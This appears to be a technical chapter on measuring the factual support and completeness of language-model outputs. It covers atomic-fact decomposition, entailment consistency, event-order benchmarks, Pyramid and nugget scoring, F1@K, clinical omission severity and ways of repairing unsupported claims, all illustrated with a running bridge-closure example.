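The trouble comes from artificial consequences, such as "the bridge closed in March, or repairs will finish by summer", which adds nothing to the claim that the bridge closed in March. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner proposed counting only relevant consequences, which are atoms, negated atoms, and "or" statements built from them with no unnecessary parts. A conjunction of two consequences doesn't count as a third, and neither does a consequence with an arbitrary alternative attached.

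If an output is a list of atoms, its relevant consequences are those atoms. If n of them are supported and k are not, the supported share is n/(n + k), which is the support rate. This gives evaluators a principled reason to count atomic facts, beyond convenience.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a condition that is equally useful for decomposition. Taken together, the relevant consequences must be equivalent to the original theory. Atoms alone do not always meet this condition. "Lorries or frost caused the cracks" entails neither "lorries caused the cracks" nor "frost caused the cracks", so it has to stay on the list as one fact. Dropping "after" from the bridge summary also breaks the condition, because readers can't recover the order of events from the remaining facts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that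 guarantees a split into atoms will preserve truth.

Even with relevance, what counts as an atom still depends on the language. This is the philosophical form of a practical problem described earlier, that support rates from different decomposition methods are not comparable. Metropolitansky and Larson show how far splitting can go with the sentence "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides naturally into one claim about each state. A decomposer could also list that some state has such a ban, that California has banned something, and even that "California exists". For this reason, Metropolitansky and Larson don't test decompositions for atomicity.

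Those last three statements are weaker consequences of the claims already listed, and counting them inflates the score. If a decomposer added "there are cracks in the bridge" and "Harlow Bridge exists" to the five facts from the original bridge summary, the support rate would rise from 2/5 (40%) to 4/7 (57%).

The claim about lorries should therefore get one verdict, as written, with no partial credit for the cracks. But when a claim takes for granted something that no other fact states, that presupposition is worth listing once as a separate fact. The decomposition prompt in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) includes a step for adding such presuppositions. If the summary had contained only the sentence about lorries, "there were cracks" would belong on the list. In the actual summary, the fact about a quarter of the supports already covers the cracks.

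### Parts and wholes

If R is the reference text and a₁ to aₙ are the facts in an output, then

R entails "a₁ and a₂ and … and aₙ" exactly when R entails every one of them.

If R entails the whole list, it entails each item, because the list entails each of its items. Conversely, if R entails each item, then all the items are true in every situation that fits R, so the whole list is true in those situations too.

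A set of supported facts therefore cannot jointly entail anything unsupported, so once all the facts have passed, checking their strict consequences is unnecessary. The reordered bridge summary misleads because readers infer more than its sentences entail.

The rule holds only under strict entailment. It fails under the older standard, which requires only that a statement is most likely true. In the million-ticket raffle mentioned earlier, any given ticket most likely lost, but not all of them did. Verifiers have the same problem, because their verdicts are only probably right. If each "supported" verdict has a 95% chance of being correct and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 facts in an output are actually supported is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

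Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, tested whether language models' verdicts on the parts of a sentence are consistent with their verdict on the whole. They took 1,000 sentence pairs from Bowman and colleagues' corpus and split the second sentence of each pair into atoms. Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, judged whether the first sentence entailed, contradicted or left open the whole second sentence, then judged each atom the same way. The researchers included an atom only if the model being tested confirmed that the second sentence entailed it, so that inconsistent verdicts could not be attributed to a bad split.

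The verdicts were consistent with one another in 87.9% of examples for GPT-4o and 74.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the other four models in between. When a model judged a whole sentence entailed, it judged at least one of the sentence's atoms not entailed between 11% and 30% of the time.

Consistency was much lower when the verdict on the whole sentence was wrong. Llama 3 8B, for instance, was consistent on 88.2% of the examples it got right and 41.2% of those it got wrong. Inconsistency is therefore a useful warning sign, and it is easy to check. An evaluator can ask the verifier about both the whole sentence and its individual facts, then send cases where the verdicts disagree to a person. It is less clear which verdict to trust. For all six models, combining the verdicts on individual facts was less accurate than asking about the whole sentence, though these were short sentences, on which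 splitting tends to help least. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, describes similar inconsistencies in fact-checking models asked about statements joined by "and", "or" and "if".

One rule in the test is not strictly valid. Srikanth and Rudinger assume that if the reference contradicts a sentence, it must contradict at least one of the sentence's atoms. Suppose the news item had reported cracks in only two supports, without identifying them, and a summary listed the first, fourth and seventh as cracked. The news item would neither support nor contradict any one of these claims, but they could not all be true. The conflict would not change the support rate, since all three claims are already unsupported, but a count of contradictions would miss it.

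### Reasoning over several facts and passages at once

A verifier can also take relations into account by computing all its verdicts together. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) does this for outputs checked against retrieved passages, which may disagree with one another. Each atomic fact starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each passage with 0.99. A language model estimates how strongly each passage entails or contradicts each fact, and how the passages relate to one another. The program then combines these estimates into a final probability for each fact.

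In the paper's example, one passage entails a fact with a probability of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a probability of 0.9. The fact's resulting probability is 0.32, and it fails. If a third passage contradicts the second, the second counts for much less, the fact's probability rises to 0.59, and it passes.

With Llama 3.1 70B, FactReasoner had an F1 score of 0.83 on 157 human-labeled biographies, and FActScore's method had 0.73. Nearly all the improvement came from comparing each fact with every retrieved passage, including those retrieved for other facts. A version that used only the passages retrieved for each fact scored 0.71. Adding the relations between passages made no difference, apparently because most of the related passages agreed.

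These comparisons take a lot of computation. Checking 30 facts against 60 different passages takes 1,800 comparisons, and about 3,500 more if the program also compares the passages with each other. A simple verifier would need 30. The extra work may be worthwhile for a collection of conflicting documents, but it helps little when the reference is a single consistent text.

FactReasoner also doesn't link the output's facts to each other, so it could not connect the three claims about cracked supports and would give the reordered bridge summary a perfect score.

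### What readers add

In *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) describe several ways in which a logically sound statement can mislead. For example, "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her" is literally true even if John decided before the fight, but readers take "and" to mean "and then", and often "and so".

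Their other examples start from a single fact, that tariffs for France will rise by 10%. It follows logically that tariffs will rise for either France or some other European countries. This is the same kind of artificial "or" statement that caused trouble for Popper, and here it will make readers think other countries may be affected. It also follows that a rise is possible, but "possible" suggests that it might not happen. A summary can therefore mislead by being vaguer than its source, which is why the rule adopted earlier allows vaguer statements only if they do not mislead.

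Chan and colleagues propose a remedy called claim expansion but report no tests of it. A language model lists the further conclusions that people would probably draw from a claim, a program checks each one, and the claim's score is the share that pass. The score has the same weakness as counting consequences, because it depends on how many conclusions the model lists. Ten harmless conclusions can hide a damaging one. The list is still useful as long as the evaluator keeps it out of the support rate.

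### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether evaluators notice false stories made from true events. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. A rearranged version puts the outing with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

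The benchmark has 1,303 items, 666 based on transcripts of television episodes and 637 on works of literature. The source texts average about 4,200 words, and each comes with a correct summary of about 260 words. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events in chronological order, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary one event at a time, with instructions to treat each event as happening after the previous ones. Zheng and colleagues measured the shuffling as

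shuffle degree = pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events puts one pair out of order and gives a shuffle degree of 0.1. Each item has a correct summary and four false ones, which range from "easy" (0.80 to 0.90, almost completely reversed) to "extreme" (0.05 to 0.15, with very few pairs out of order). It also has reworded versions of all five, which may use devices such as flashbacks. Annotators checked 200 of the false summaries and found that nearly all changed the story's meaning while leaving the individual events intact.

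The results are AUC scores, which give the probability that a method scores a correct summary above a false one. Guessing gives 50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (GPT-4o mini) | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| AlignScore (one sentence at a time) | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3 32B, whole summary | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
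| GPT-4o mini, whole summary | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore (GPT-4o mini) | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore's method did no better than chance, as expected, because it discards the order before checking anything. The same model scored 64.23 when it read each summary whole, which was the best result among existing methods but still far from solving the task. The Qwen3 models' scores rose from 50.90 with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.49 with 32 billion, so larger models may well score higher.

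Zheng and colleagues describe the false summaries as containing only true statements, which is a little generous. A summary that reports one event and then uses "afterwards" to introduce an earlier one has stated something false, and a decomposer that kept the link would give the verifier a false fact to reject. But when a summary merely places one event after the other, readers infer the false order themselves, and better decomposition is not enough to catch the error.

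DoveScore is their repair. It separates event facts, such as a resignation, from descriptive facts, such as an octopus having three hearts, and checks both kinds against the source. It then puts the supported events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary, and compares the two orders:

DoveScore = α × S_E × S_EO + (1 − α) × S_D

S_E is the share of event facts that are supported, S_D is the share of descriptive facts that are supported, and α is the share of all facts that are events. S_EO is one minus the shuffle degree of the supported events.

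Suppose a summary reports that Harlow Bridge has eight supports, that it closed in March, and that inspectors *then* found cracks. All three facts are supported, so the summary's support rate is 100%. Two of the three are events, so α is 2/3. The only pair of events is in the wrong order, so S_EO is 0, and the DoveScore is 2/3 × 1 × 0 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. The penalty is large because there are only two events. With ten events, one swapped pair would reduce S_EO by only about 2%, even if the swap reversed cause and effect.

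The sorting step also has to take the meaning of the text into account. The original bridge summary mentions the closure before the inspection but uses "after" to give their correct order, so a program that sorted events by order of mention would wrongly penalise it.

DoveScore averaged nearly 15 points more than FActScore's method, but only one point more than asking the same model to score the whole summary, and it did slightly worse at the extreme level. Scoring the whole summary is much simpler and almost as good at detecting a problem, but it doesn't show which events are out of order, as DoveScore does.

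### Conclusions that the model writes down

Language models sometimes include conclusions they have drawn from the source text in their output. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) calls this circumstantial inference. In one dialogue, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter, which is plausible, but Cameron might equally be talking to a spouse.

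Two linguists marked the errors in summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, two models from 2023. About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the two models' errors, compared with 1% of the errors by BART, an older summarisation model. BART's errors were mostly logical ones, such as a wrong verb or a misplaced negation. As models got better at understanding conversations, more of their errors were the kind a human reader might make.

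These additions are easier to handle than an implied order of events, because they appear in the output as facts that the verifier can check. But existing checkers did badly on them. On the summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca, two versions of SummaC did no better than guessing. ChatGPT had a balanced accuracy of 61.6% when given a few examples and a single question about consistency. This rose to 70.3% with a separate prompt for each type of error, followed by a recheck of any errors found. Asking about specific types of inference seems to work better than asking whether everything is supported.

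Evaluators disagree about whether to count such inferences as errors. Ferracane and colleagues think these inferences can be reasonable in casual conversation, where speakers leave out what they both know, but point out that inferring diabetes from a doctor's discussion of blood sugar is much more serious than guessing a family relationship. The examples in *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of novel summaries, also allow "reasonable inference". In one, a character's injuries are healing and snow is holding up the troops, so a summary may state that he is expected to march south in the spring.

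Under the rule adopted earlier, the claims about the daughter and the spring march are both unsupported, because a reader could accept the source and still reject them. An evaluator of fiction summaries might reasonably relax the rule, but should write the exception into it before judging starts.

### A procedure for checking implied conclusions

Most of the missing meaning concerns what caused what, what happened first, and how things compare. The decomposition prompt in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* has a step that restores omitted relations of exactly these three kinds. That step deals with links that the output states or clearly relies on. For links that only a reader would supply, the evaluator can add a short check after the ordinary verdicts:

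1. **List the conclusions.** Give the output, without the reference text, to a person or a model. Ask separately which causes, which order of events and which comparisons a typical reader would take from it. Anyone who has seen the reference text is likely to fill in the correct order without noticing.
2. **Remove repeats and far-fetched items.** Drop anything already on the list of facts, and anything that follows only from a fact that has already failed, so that one error doesn't count twice. Running the step several times and keeping the conclusions that recur helps to remove inferences that the model has invented.
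3. **Verify what remains.** Use the same reference text and the same three verdicts. If the reference text invites an unsupported conclusion in the same way, note it but don't hold it against the output. Otherwise, a word-for-word copy of the reference text could fail.
4. **Report the result separately.** Give the share of outputs with at least one unsupported implied conclusion beside the support rate. Combining the two would make the score depend on the length of the list.

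For the original bridge summary, the check might produce these conclusions:

| Conclusion | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The inspection came before the closure | Order | Supported |
| The cracks were the reason for the closure | Cause | The news item suggests the same |
| The other six supports are sound | Comparison | The news item suggests the same |
| The bridge will reopen by summer | Order | Follows from a fact that has already failed |

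None of these adds a new error. For the reordered summary, the list would include "the bridge closed before inspectors found the cracks", which the news item contradicts. The evaluator would report a support rate of 100% and one contradicted conclusion.

With thousands of outputs, it takes less work to ask a single question about each one. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between language models, gives a judge all the atomic facts from a news article and the subset that survived the discussion. The judge then decides whether the subset would significantly mislead a reader through omission, framing, emphasis or a false impression of cause. Subsets that kept more of the facts were less likely to mislead, but the correlation was weak, at −0.31 for news. The risk of misleading also depended on which facts were missing, especially when they were caveats or conditions.

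## Checking completeness: what the output leaves out

An editor could raise the bridge summary's support rate from 40% to 100% by cutting it to "Harlow Bridge closed in March," but the summary would then leave out the cracks and the cost.

A completeness score would show that the output omitted material. Evaluators should report this score separately from the support rate, because in a combined score, including more facts from the reference could offset invented ones.

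### Scoring the bridge summary

The evaluator lists the key facts in the reference text and drops the minor ones or gives them less weight. A verifier then decides whether the output entails each remaining fact.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) includes a prompt for this check. The judge must assume the key fact is true, ignore outside knowledge, combine several sentences where necessary, and list the sentences that convey the fact. A person can then confirm a verdict by reading one or two sentences. This prompt should be separate from the prompt for finding unsupported facts, because judges tend to confuse the two kinds of error.

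| Key fact in the news item | Conveyed? | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow Bridge has closed | Yes | "closed in March" |
| Inspectors found cracks in its supports | Yes | "cracks in a quarter of its supports" |
| Repairs are expected to cost £4 million | Yes | "will cost £4 million" |
| No one was hurt | No | |

The summary conveys three of the four key facts, so its completeness is 75%.

The claim that repairs will cost £4 million failed the support check because the reference gives £4 million only as the expected cost. It still counts towards completeness, because a reader who believes it also knows the expected cost. Deleting the claim would raise the support rate from 2/5 to 2/4 and lower completeness from 3/4 to 2/4.

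The completeness score depends heavily on how the key facts are worded. If the list had copied the news item's details, it would have included "closed on 3 March" and "cracks in two of its eight supports". The summary entails neither, since it gives only the month and the proportion, so its completeness would fall to 1/4. A key fact should include only the detail that the output's readers need. For most news readers "closed" is enough, but a key fact about a prescription needs the dose.

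### Several human summaries

Competent people disagree about what a summary should contain. At the 2003 Document Understanding Conference, a competition for summarisation systems, judges compared each summary with a single model summary written by a person. Some human summaries scored as low as 0.1, and some machine summaries as high as 0.5.

Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, proposed the Pyramid method, which uses disagreement between summarisers to weight content. Several people summarise the same documents, and annotators look for pieces of content, each no longer than a clause, that recur across the summaries. Each piece's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one set about the Lockerbie bombing, all four summaries reported that two Libyans had been accused, so that fact had a weight of 4. Three dated the indictment to 1991,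 so the date had a weight of 3.

Suppose four people summarise the bridge item. All four mention the closure, three the cracks, two the cost, and one that nobody was hurt. The Pyramid score is

score = total weight of the facts in the summary ÷ highest total weight possible with the same number of facts

A summary that reports the closure and the lack of injuries has a weight of 4 + 1 = 5. The best possible pair, the closure and the cracks, has a weight of 7, so the summary scores 5/7, or 0.71. But a summary that reports only the closure gets a perfect 4/4. The Pyramid score therefore measures how well a writer chose facts for a given length, not how complete the summary is. To measure completeness with the same weights, the evaluator divides by the total weight of the whole list. The closure alone then scores 4/10, and the original bridge summary scores 9/10.

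Nenkova and Passonneau also tested how many human summaries the method needs. They collected ten for each of three sets of documents and treated the scores from nine-summary pyramids as correct. With a single human summary, comparisons between two summaries went wrong about 35% of the time. The error rate was 14% with four and 10% with five, and with four or more the method practically never ranked the worse summary above the better one. Nenkova and Passonneau recommend using four or five, though they admit that building a pyramid is laborious.

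The method also treats the facts most people mention as the most important. That is reasonable for news, but in medicine, an allergy that only one of four doctors remembered to write down would get the lowest weight.

### A list written by a model

In *FineSurE*, Song, Su and colleagues (2024) define a key fact as a concise sentence conveying one key piece of information and involving at most two or three entities. They prefer lists of key facts written by people, but where none exists, GPT-4 can derive one from a reference summary. GPT-4 then matches each key fact to the sentences that convey it in the summary being evaluated.

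One test of key-fact lists used news summaries from 25 systems, for which people had already written key facts and marked which ones each summary contained. Automatic completeness scores correlated with human scores at 0.69 using the human lists and 0.57 using GPT-4's lists. An older method that asks GPT-4 to rate qualities such as relevance on a scale reached only 0.31. For ranking the 25 systems, the gap between the lists was smaller, with correlations of 0.95 for the human lists and 0.91 for GPT-4's. A model's list seems good enough for comparing systems, but it is noticeably worse than a human list for judging a single summary.

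FineSurE also measures conciseness, which is the share of the output's sentences that convey at least one key fact. This is useful because an output that copied the entire reference text would score perfectly on both support and completeness. In the bridge summary, the sentence about lorries conveys no key fact, so conciseness is 2/3.

### Vital and okay nuggets

NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has scored answers by their "nuggets" since 2003. A nugget is a fact specific enough for a judge to decide whether an answer contains it. A good answer must contain the "vital" nuggets, while "okay" nuggets are worthwhile but optional.

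Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe an automated version for a competition in which systems answered web queries from a large collection of documents. GPT-4o read the relevant passages in batches and updated a list of up to 30 nuggets as it went. It labelled each nugget vital or okay, and the program kept the top 20. GPT-4o then decided whether each answer conveyed each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score ignores both okay nuggets and partial matches:

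strict vital score = vital nuggets fully conveyed ÷ all vital nuggets

A weighted alternative counts each okay nugget as half a vital one. Suppose the closure and the cracks are vital and the other two bridge facts are okay. The summary's strict vital score is then 2/2, and its weighted score is (2 + 0.5) ÷ (2 + 1), or 83%. Relabelling "no one was hurt" as vital would lower the strict score to 2/3.

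For 21 queries, Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic scores with scores from NIST's assessors, who had edited the nugget lists and done the matching by hand. The two methods ranked the 45 competing systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 (1 means the same order). Agreement was weaker across individual answers, with a tau of 0.32.

The two methods gave very different scores in one published example, where the query was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. GPT-4o listed nine vital nuggets and marked four of them (44%) as fully conveyed by one system's answer. The edited list had six, and the assessor found one of them (17%) in the answer. Both lists included the fact that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. The answer mentions transport to the coast but no forts, and GPT-4o counted this as conveying the fact while the assessor did not. The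 importance labels also differed. When GPT-4o worked from the passages that NIST had judged relevant, it labelled the rulers' alliances with European traders "okay" and the benefits they gained "vital". The assessors, who had not seen those labels, marked the alliances "vital" and the benefits "okay".

*The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), a later analysis of the same competition, found that automatic scores agreed better with manual ones when people controlled the list and the model did only the matching. FineSurE's results suggest the same. When human time is limited, it should go into the list. NIST's assessors spent about an hour editing each list, but a finished list can be used to score every system's answer to that query.

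For long requests, evaluators also need to check how well the answer covers each subtopic. The 2025 competition used requests of several sentences, such as one about the effects of sport on society that also asks about athletes' pay, equipment and training. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how two models split each request into short subtopics, which people then corrected. Assigning nuggets to subtopics shows whether an answer covers pay thoroughly but ignores equipment, which a single total would hide.

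### Weights from relevance and salience

Jafari and colleagues replace the two labels with a scale. Their program retrieves passages for a question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and again for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. (The two ratings probably overlap, because the prompt defines salience as importance for answering the question.) The program rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1, so that a 5 becomes 1, a 3 becomes 0.5 and a 1 becomes 0. The weight of a fact is

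importance = α × relevance + β × salience

where α and β set the balance between the two. Then

weighted completeness = total importance of the key facts conveyed ÷ total importance of all key facts

With α and β both equal to 1, a judge might rate the bridge facts as follows:

| Key fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The closure | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| The cracks | 5 | 4 | 1.75 |
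| The expected cost | 4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| No injuries | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The summary conveys 5 of the 6 points, or 83%. If the judge had given the lack of injuries two 5s, the score would have been 5/7, or 71%.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models released in 2025 or earlier on 183 requests for biographies and 200 questions from each of two collections, LongFact and LongForm. Each cell gives precision, then recall, as percentages, with all key facts weighted equally.

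| Model | Biographies | LongFact | LongForm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 / 5.0 | 35.9 / 30.3 | 22.7 / 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0 / 9.9 | 34.4 / 31.8 | 27.7 / 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.3 / 3.0 | 36.5 / 34.7 | 20.1 / 4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.9 / 4.8 | 35.5 / 37.9 | 20.7 / 6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3 / 9.1 | 38.6 / 42.6 | 33.4 / 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 14.1 / 10.9 | 28.6 / 44.4 | 24.5 / 8.3 |

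The paper's conclusion that models do much better on precision than on recall holds for the biographies and LongForm, but not for LongFact, where three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

All the scores are very low. It seems implausible that Wikipedia supports only 14% of what a good model writes about a person who has a Wikipedia article. Most of the failed claims were missing from the retrieved passages rather than contradicted by them, so the passages may have covered too little. The key facts, which averaged only 7 to 11 per question, came from the same passages, so any gaps would distort recall as well. An evaluator with a fixed reference text avoids this problem.

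On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the highest recall, but it made about 60 claims per answer and had the lowest precision. GPT-4o mini made about 38 claims per answer, came within two points of Gemini's recall and had the highest precision. When Jafari and colleagues ranked the key facts by importance, they found that models covered the few most important ones more reliably than the full set. An unweighted recall score can therefore make an answer look worse than it is.

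### F1@K, for answers with no list of key facts

Some questions have no single reference text from which to draw key facts. For these, the 2024 method SAFE replaces the list with a number, K, the count of supported facts that a complete answer should contain. *VERISCORE* (2024) sets out the formula. For an answer with S supported facts out of C facts in total,

precision P = S ÷ C

recall R = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K

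F1@K = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Suppose an answer has 18 supported facts and 2 unsupported ones, and K is 30. Then P is 18/20 = 0.90, R is 18/30 = 0.60, and F1@K, their harmonic mean, is 2PR/(P + R) = 1.08/1.50 = 0.72. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers than to the higher, so an answer that is very short or mostly wrong cannot score well.

The usual objection is that nobody knows what K should be. VERISCORE uses the median number of facts that the tested models' answers contain in each subject area. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported facts instead, and *FactAlign* (2024) sets K at 100. The choice can change the score of the same answer completely:

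| K | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

A median also depends on which models took part. If the other models start to write longer answers, K rises and an unchanged answer scores lower. A more basic problem is that the formula counts all facts equally, so eighteen trivial facts give the same recall as eighteen essential ones.

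*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported facts directly. This count is more transparent, but readers still can't tell whether 18 facts is a lot for the question.

A better solution is to list reference facts for each question. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact: Enhancing Long-Form Factuality Evaluation*, argue that a fixed K overestimates coverage on simple questions and underestimates it on complex ones. (Their VeriFact is unrelated to the system of the same name that checks patient records.) They compiled reference facts for 1,096 questions. For 649 questions that people had asked chatbots, they collected answers from four leading models of 2024, extracted the facts and kept those that web searches supported. For the other 447, which came from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, they used facts from highly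 rated human answers.

The lists reveal incomplete answers that F1@K might not. When asked why English is not the official language of the United States, Llama 3.1 70B replied, in effect, that it isn't. Its precision was 100%, but its recall was 34% because it gave none of the reasons.

But these lists depend on who wrote the answers behind them. GPT-4o's recall was 77% on the chatbot questions and 17% on the Reddit questions. Its own answers had contributed to the chatbot lists, which may have raised its recall there. But Qwen2.5 72B's recall also fell, from 64% to 16%, though it had contributed no answers. Its precision fell only from 85% to 78%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that human answers are more varied than model answers, so one model's facts tend to match another's. GPT-4o's 77% recall may therefore partly reflect how similar its answers are to those of other models.

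Liu, Thoma and Rettinger consider both K and reference facts too subjective, so they report precision alone. That is defensible in a study of how to split sentences, but if precision alone is used to choose a summarisation system, a system can score well by writing very little. When a reference text exists, a list of its key facts can replace K, and readers can at least inspect that list.

### When more coverage is not better

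Completeness scores favor longer outputs, which have more chances to include each key fact. This is the opposite of the support rate's bias. Pradeep and colleagues found that longer answers generally conveyed more vital nuggets, although the number varied widely among answers of the same length. A fair comparison therefore needs a length limit (400 words in that competition), or at least the average output length beside each score.

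People don't always prefer the more complete answer. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes seven systems entered in that competition, which allowed reports of up to 1,024 words. NIST's judges compared reports from two of them. On a first batch of 17 requests, judges gave an overall preference and favoured a system built on the open-weight model GLM-5, even though it had lower automated coverage. On a second batch of 25, judges had a list of facts (nuggets) to guide them and favoured the other system, built on GPT-5.6, whose reports were about a quarter longer on average. The two batches also used different requests, so the guidance may not explain the whole reversal. But it seems likely that judges with a list of facts reward coverage more than ordinary readers do.

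### How much harm an omission does

A simple count of omissions gives a missing cough the same weight as a missing allergy, so Asgari and colleagues graded the errors in their clinical notes by severity. In each of 18 experiments, GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 mock consultations, for 450 notes in all. Two doctors reviewed every note, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

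| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that an individual hallucination was much more likely than an individual omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, and a patient's risk depends on the total number of major errors.

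They then estimated the risk from the major errors with a method adapted from the rules for medical devices. It combines the likelihood of an error, from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%), with its worst plausible consequence, from a brief minor injury to several deaths.

A single omission can also do more harm than an addition, because the reader has nothing to question. A doctor who sees an unexpected diagnosis in a note can check the transcript or ask the patient. If the note omits a penicillin allergy, the doctor may assume the patient has none and prescribe penicillin. One of the later prompts in the study required GPT-4 to state in every note whether the patient had drug allergies, so a note without an allergy entry would look incomplete. Of the major omissions, 55% concerned the patient's current problem, and 35% concerned medical history, medication, or family and social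 circumstances.

Changing the prompt could reduce both hallucinations and omissions. One revision cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. But when GPT-4 had to extract a list of facts from the transcript before writing, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47. Notes written by doctors had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's but fewer omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the original prompts, and they tested only GPT-4, which is now old.

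Newer work has also found that hallucination and omission rates can fall together. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, compared single models with a system of several cooperating models. The system lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%.

Few studies of medical summaries assess the harm that errors could cause patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* rated potential harm in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summaries of 100 visits and found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average can still include a serious omission, such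 as a missing allergy, so evaluators of medical outputs should report the number of major omissions as well as completeness.

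## Removing facts that the reference text does not contain

An editor can delete an unsupported fact, weaken it, correct it from the reference text, or leave it in and flag it for the reader. The table shows some of these repairs to the bridge summary.

| Repair | Resulting text | Support rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harlow Bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks in a quarter of its supports. Heavy lorries caused the cracks. Repairs will cost £4 million and finish by summer. | 2/5 | 3/4 |
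| Delete all three unsupported facts | Harlow Bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks in a quarter of its supports. | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| Delete two and weaken the cost | Harlow Bridge closed in March after inspectors found cracks in a quarter of its supports. Repairs are expected to cost £4 million. | 3/3 | 3/4 |
| Flag all three | The original text, with a mark beside each unsupported fact | 2/5 | 3/4 |

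Either deleting every unsupported claim or changing "will" to "are expected to" brings the support rate to 100%, but only deletion removes a key fact.

### Choosing a repair

Weakening a claim works only when the reference text supports the weaker version. Adding "may" to the claim about lorries would still leave it unsupported. An editor can correct a claim only when the reference text contradicts it. If the summary had put the cost at £6 million, the editor could take the right figure from the news item. But the news item gives no completion date to replace "by summer", so the editor can only delete that claim or, if the user asked about the date, write that the news item does not give one.

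*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024) divides errors in a similar way, but checks them against web documents instead of a fixed text. Changing a phrase can usually fix a wrong name, date or verb, such as the wrong day in Lionel Messi's date of birth. The paper recommends removing invented material, opinions, sentences that are entirely wrong, and claims that no document supports or contradicts, such as the claim that Messi enjoys singing to his family.

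Flagging makes sense when the claim may well be true and a person will read the output anyway. For instance, a doctor could confirm whether the patient in the VeriFact example had vomited. But readers will start to ignore flags if too many are false alarms.

### What deletion breaks

Suppose the summary had ended "Repairs will finish by summer. They are expected to cost £4 million." Deleting the first of these sentences leaves "They" directly after the sentence about cracks in the supports. "They" now seems to refer to the supports, so the deletion has created an unsupported claim about their cost. Decontextualised facts avoid this problem while they are on a list, but it can return when a program edits the original prose.

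Removing a step from an argument can break later steps that depend on it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution to a maths problem that works out the slope of a line in two ways, then begins the next step with "Setting these equal". A filter that judged each step separately removed one of the slopes, so the next step no longer had two slopes to set equal.

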